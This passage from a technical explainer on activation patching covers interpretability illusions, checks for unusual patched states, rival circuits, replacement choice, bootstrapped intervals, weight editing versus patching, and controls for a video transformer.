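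Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network shows why the definition is open to dispute. We can describe its hidden state with three new axes: $v$, $(1,-1,2)/\sqrt{6}$ and $(1,-1,-1)/\sqrt{3}$. Now $v$, the "false" direction, carries the whole signal, the second axis varies without affecting the output, and the third is always zero. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between false and real directions is artificial in this network. They argue that real models are different, because the new axes would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

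A successful patch along $v$ shows that changing the activation in this direction can change the answer. Claiming that the model normally uses this direction also requires evidence that the component carries the information in ordinary runs.

Patching a head's whole output or a token's whole state avoids this problem, because the inserted state occurred in a real run. But it may still combine unnaturally with the states around it. If the box's tokens come from a leftward push and the rest from a rightward one, later layers receive a mixture that may match no real clip.

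One can check how unusual a patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying language models that score answers, fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary states, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It then computes the distance of a patched state $a$ from the mean:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}.$$

By default, it flags states with a distance above 2. Without an adjustment for the number of dimensions, that cutoff would flag nearly every state in ViViT, because a typical state drawn from a normal distribution in 768 dimensions has a distance of about 28. Distances measured on unpatched, held-out clips would give a better cutoff.

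The library marks a flagged patch as suspicious if it changes the output by at least 10 per cent of the original difference. Genuine patches can also have large effects, so this only identifies results to recheck. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a learned patch can activate a dormant route without making an unusually large change, so passing the distance check isn't conclusive either.

### Rival explanations for the same results

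More than one circuit usually fits a set of patching results. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can look identical in all single-head measurements on the intact model. A circuit that includes the backup would then fit those measurements as well as one that omits it.

One way to look for a rival is to remove the first circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living things from objects in four language models. It removed the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness score of 0.85, and a second search with EAP-IG then found almost nothing. This is evidence against a second compact circuit that works independently of the first. A larger and more spread-out backup could still exist, as the paper acknowledges. The search could also miss a rival that shares an essential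 connection with the first circuit, because removing that connection breaks both.

A circuit can also match the full model's score by coincidence, which Heimersheim and Nanda warn can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. Suppose the supporting components add 6 to the logit difference and the opposing ones subtract 2. A circuit with two thirds of the supporting effect and none of the opposing effect gives 4, the same as the full model. If the balance between the two effects varies between clips, comparing the outputs clip by clip would reveal the mismatch.

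Even a complete list of components does not determine which algorithm the model uses. A model that recognises the direction of a steadily moving box might compare the box's first and last positions, or it might judge the direction of each step and take a majority vote. Both methods give the same answer on every steady clip.

A clip can separate the two methods if the box moves left by four columns three times, then right by one column five times. The box ends seven columns to the left of its starting point, although most of its steps went right, so the first method answers "left" and the second answers "right". Patching can test the first account further. If a state holds the box's starting position, replacing it with the state from another clip should change the answer to whatever a comparison with the new starting position gives. A match rules out every rival account that predicts a different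 result, but an account that nobody has thought of might predict the same one.

### How scores change with the method and the clips

Ahmad and colleagues place the usual replacements for a state on a single scale, which they call the dose. Suppose a neuron has the value $a = 5$ on a leftward clip and $a' = 3$ on the matching rightward clip, with a midpoint of $m = 4$. If we replace its value on the leftward clip with $v$, the position on their scale is

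$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

The original value gives 1, the midpoint gives 0, and the value from the other clip gives −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives −4, far outside the range between the two clips' results. For another pair, with values of 5 and 4.5, setting the neuron to zero gives −19. Using a dataset average instead causes a milder version of the same problem, because the average rarely falls at the midpoint of every pair.

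Computing a circuit's faithfulness score usually involves replacing everything outside the circuit, so the choice of replacement affects hundreds of components at once. Reporting the score under at least two kinds of replacement shows how much it depends on that choice.

Scores also vary with the inputs. McGrath and colleagues used replacement states from 15 other prompts because individual replacements gave noisy results. With video, researchers may have only a few good pairs of inputs. If a head's restoration score averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs, 20 independent pairs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.63. With 200 pairs, the interval narrows to about 0.33 to 0.47.

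But if those 200 pairs come from only 20 source videos, the interval may need to be nearly as wide as before. Bootstrapping can account for this. The experimenter repeatedly draws a random set of source videos, allowing repeats and keeping all the pairs from each video, and computes the average score for each set. The middle 95 per cent of these averages forms the interval. Selecting the heads again in every draw also shows whether the same ones are chosen consistently.

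### Finding a mechanism and editing it

Meng and colleagues used patching to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, then changed the facts by editing the weights of an MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues in which such edits worked whether or not the fact appeared to be stored in the edited weights, so the layers that patching identifies may not be the best ones to edit.

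Makelov and colleagues suggest an explanation. The edit adds a simple term to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + a\,b^\top, \qquad W'h = Wh + a\,(b^\top h).$$

Suppose $b$ responds to states about the Space Needle, and $a$ raises the logit for "Paris". The edited layer then pushes the answer towards "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up. This works as long as the layer receives information that identifies the subject, even if it never stored the subject's location. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction has nearly the same effect as such an edit, so an edit can also work through a dormant route.

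Patching is used to find the mechanism a model already uses, while an edit can add a new one. Even if editing an MLP layer made ViViT separate strikes from gutter balls, the layer may not have represented the outcome before the edit. Likewise, someone who wants to correct a video model should try edits in several layers rather than rely on a patching map to choose one.

### Controls for video

Patching between two videos of the same class, such as two leftward pushes, shows how much of a patch's effect is unrelated to direction. Since the model's outputs for the two videos may hardly differ, one can divide the change in logit difference by the average gap for left-right pairs instead of the pair's own gap.

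Suppose that gap is 8, and patching the box's tokens moves the logit difference by an average of 4.8, ignoring the sign, which is 0.6 of the gap. If the same patch between two leftward pushes moves the logit difference by only 0.4, or 0.05 of the gap, the effect is largely specific to direction. If that patch moves it by 4, most of the effect probably has another cause.

One random control group isn't enough, whether it is a background region the same size as the chosen region or the same number of heads from the same blocks, because its effect may be unusually large or small. If 2 of 100 random groups have an effect at least as large as the chosen group's, the chance of such a result under random selection is about 3 in 101.

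Patching results can mislead when the choice of examples guarantees them in advance. *CIRCUITPROBE* partly had this problem because it kept only videos where masking the object made the model fail. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for finding components and broad ones for confirming a circuit. For a moving box, one could search with pairs of videos that differ only in direction, then test the proposed circuit by varying the object, speed and background while replacing every activation outside it. Patching in both directions is necessary because copying clean activations into a corrupted run can miss components that only work together (AND), while copying corrupted activations into a clean run can miss components that can substitute for each other (OR).

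### Which test each claim needs

Every test in the table should use held-out clips and report an interval across source videos.

| Claim | Required test | Controls for video |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads it from the state | New scenes and objects; a probe trained on shuffled labels |
| This state suffices for this contrast | Denoising restores the clean answer while corrupted information remains elsewhere | Same-class pairs; equally many background tokens in a region of the same shape |
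| This component is needed | Noising weakens the clean answer; if the effect is small, remove likely backups as well | Random heads from the same blocks; a second kind of replacement |
| This route carries it | Path patching changes the answer in both directions, with the other routes held fixed | Same-class pairs; random senders from the same blocks |
| This algorithm is implemented | Patches to each intermediate result change the answer exactly as the algorithm predicts | Clips on which rival algorithms give different answers; patches to states that should have no effect |
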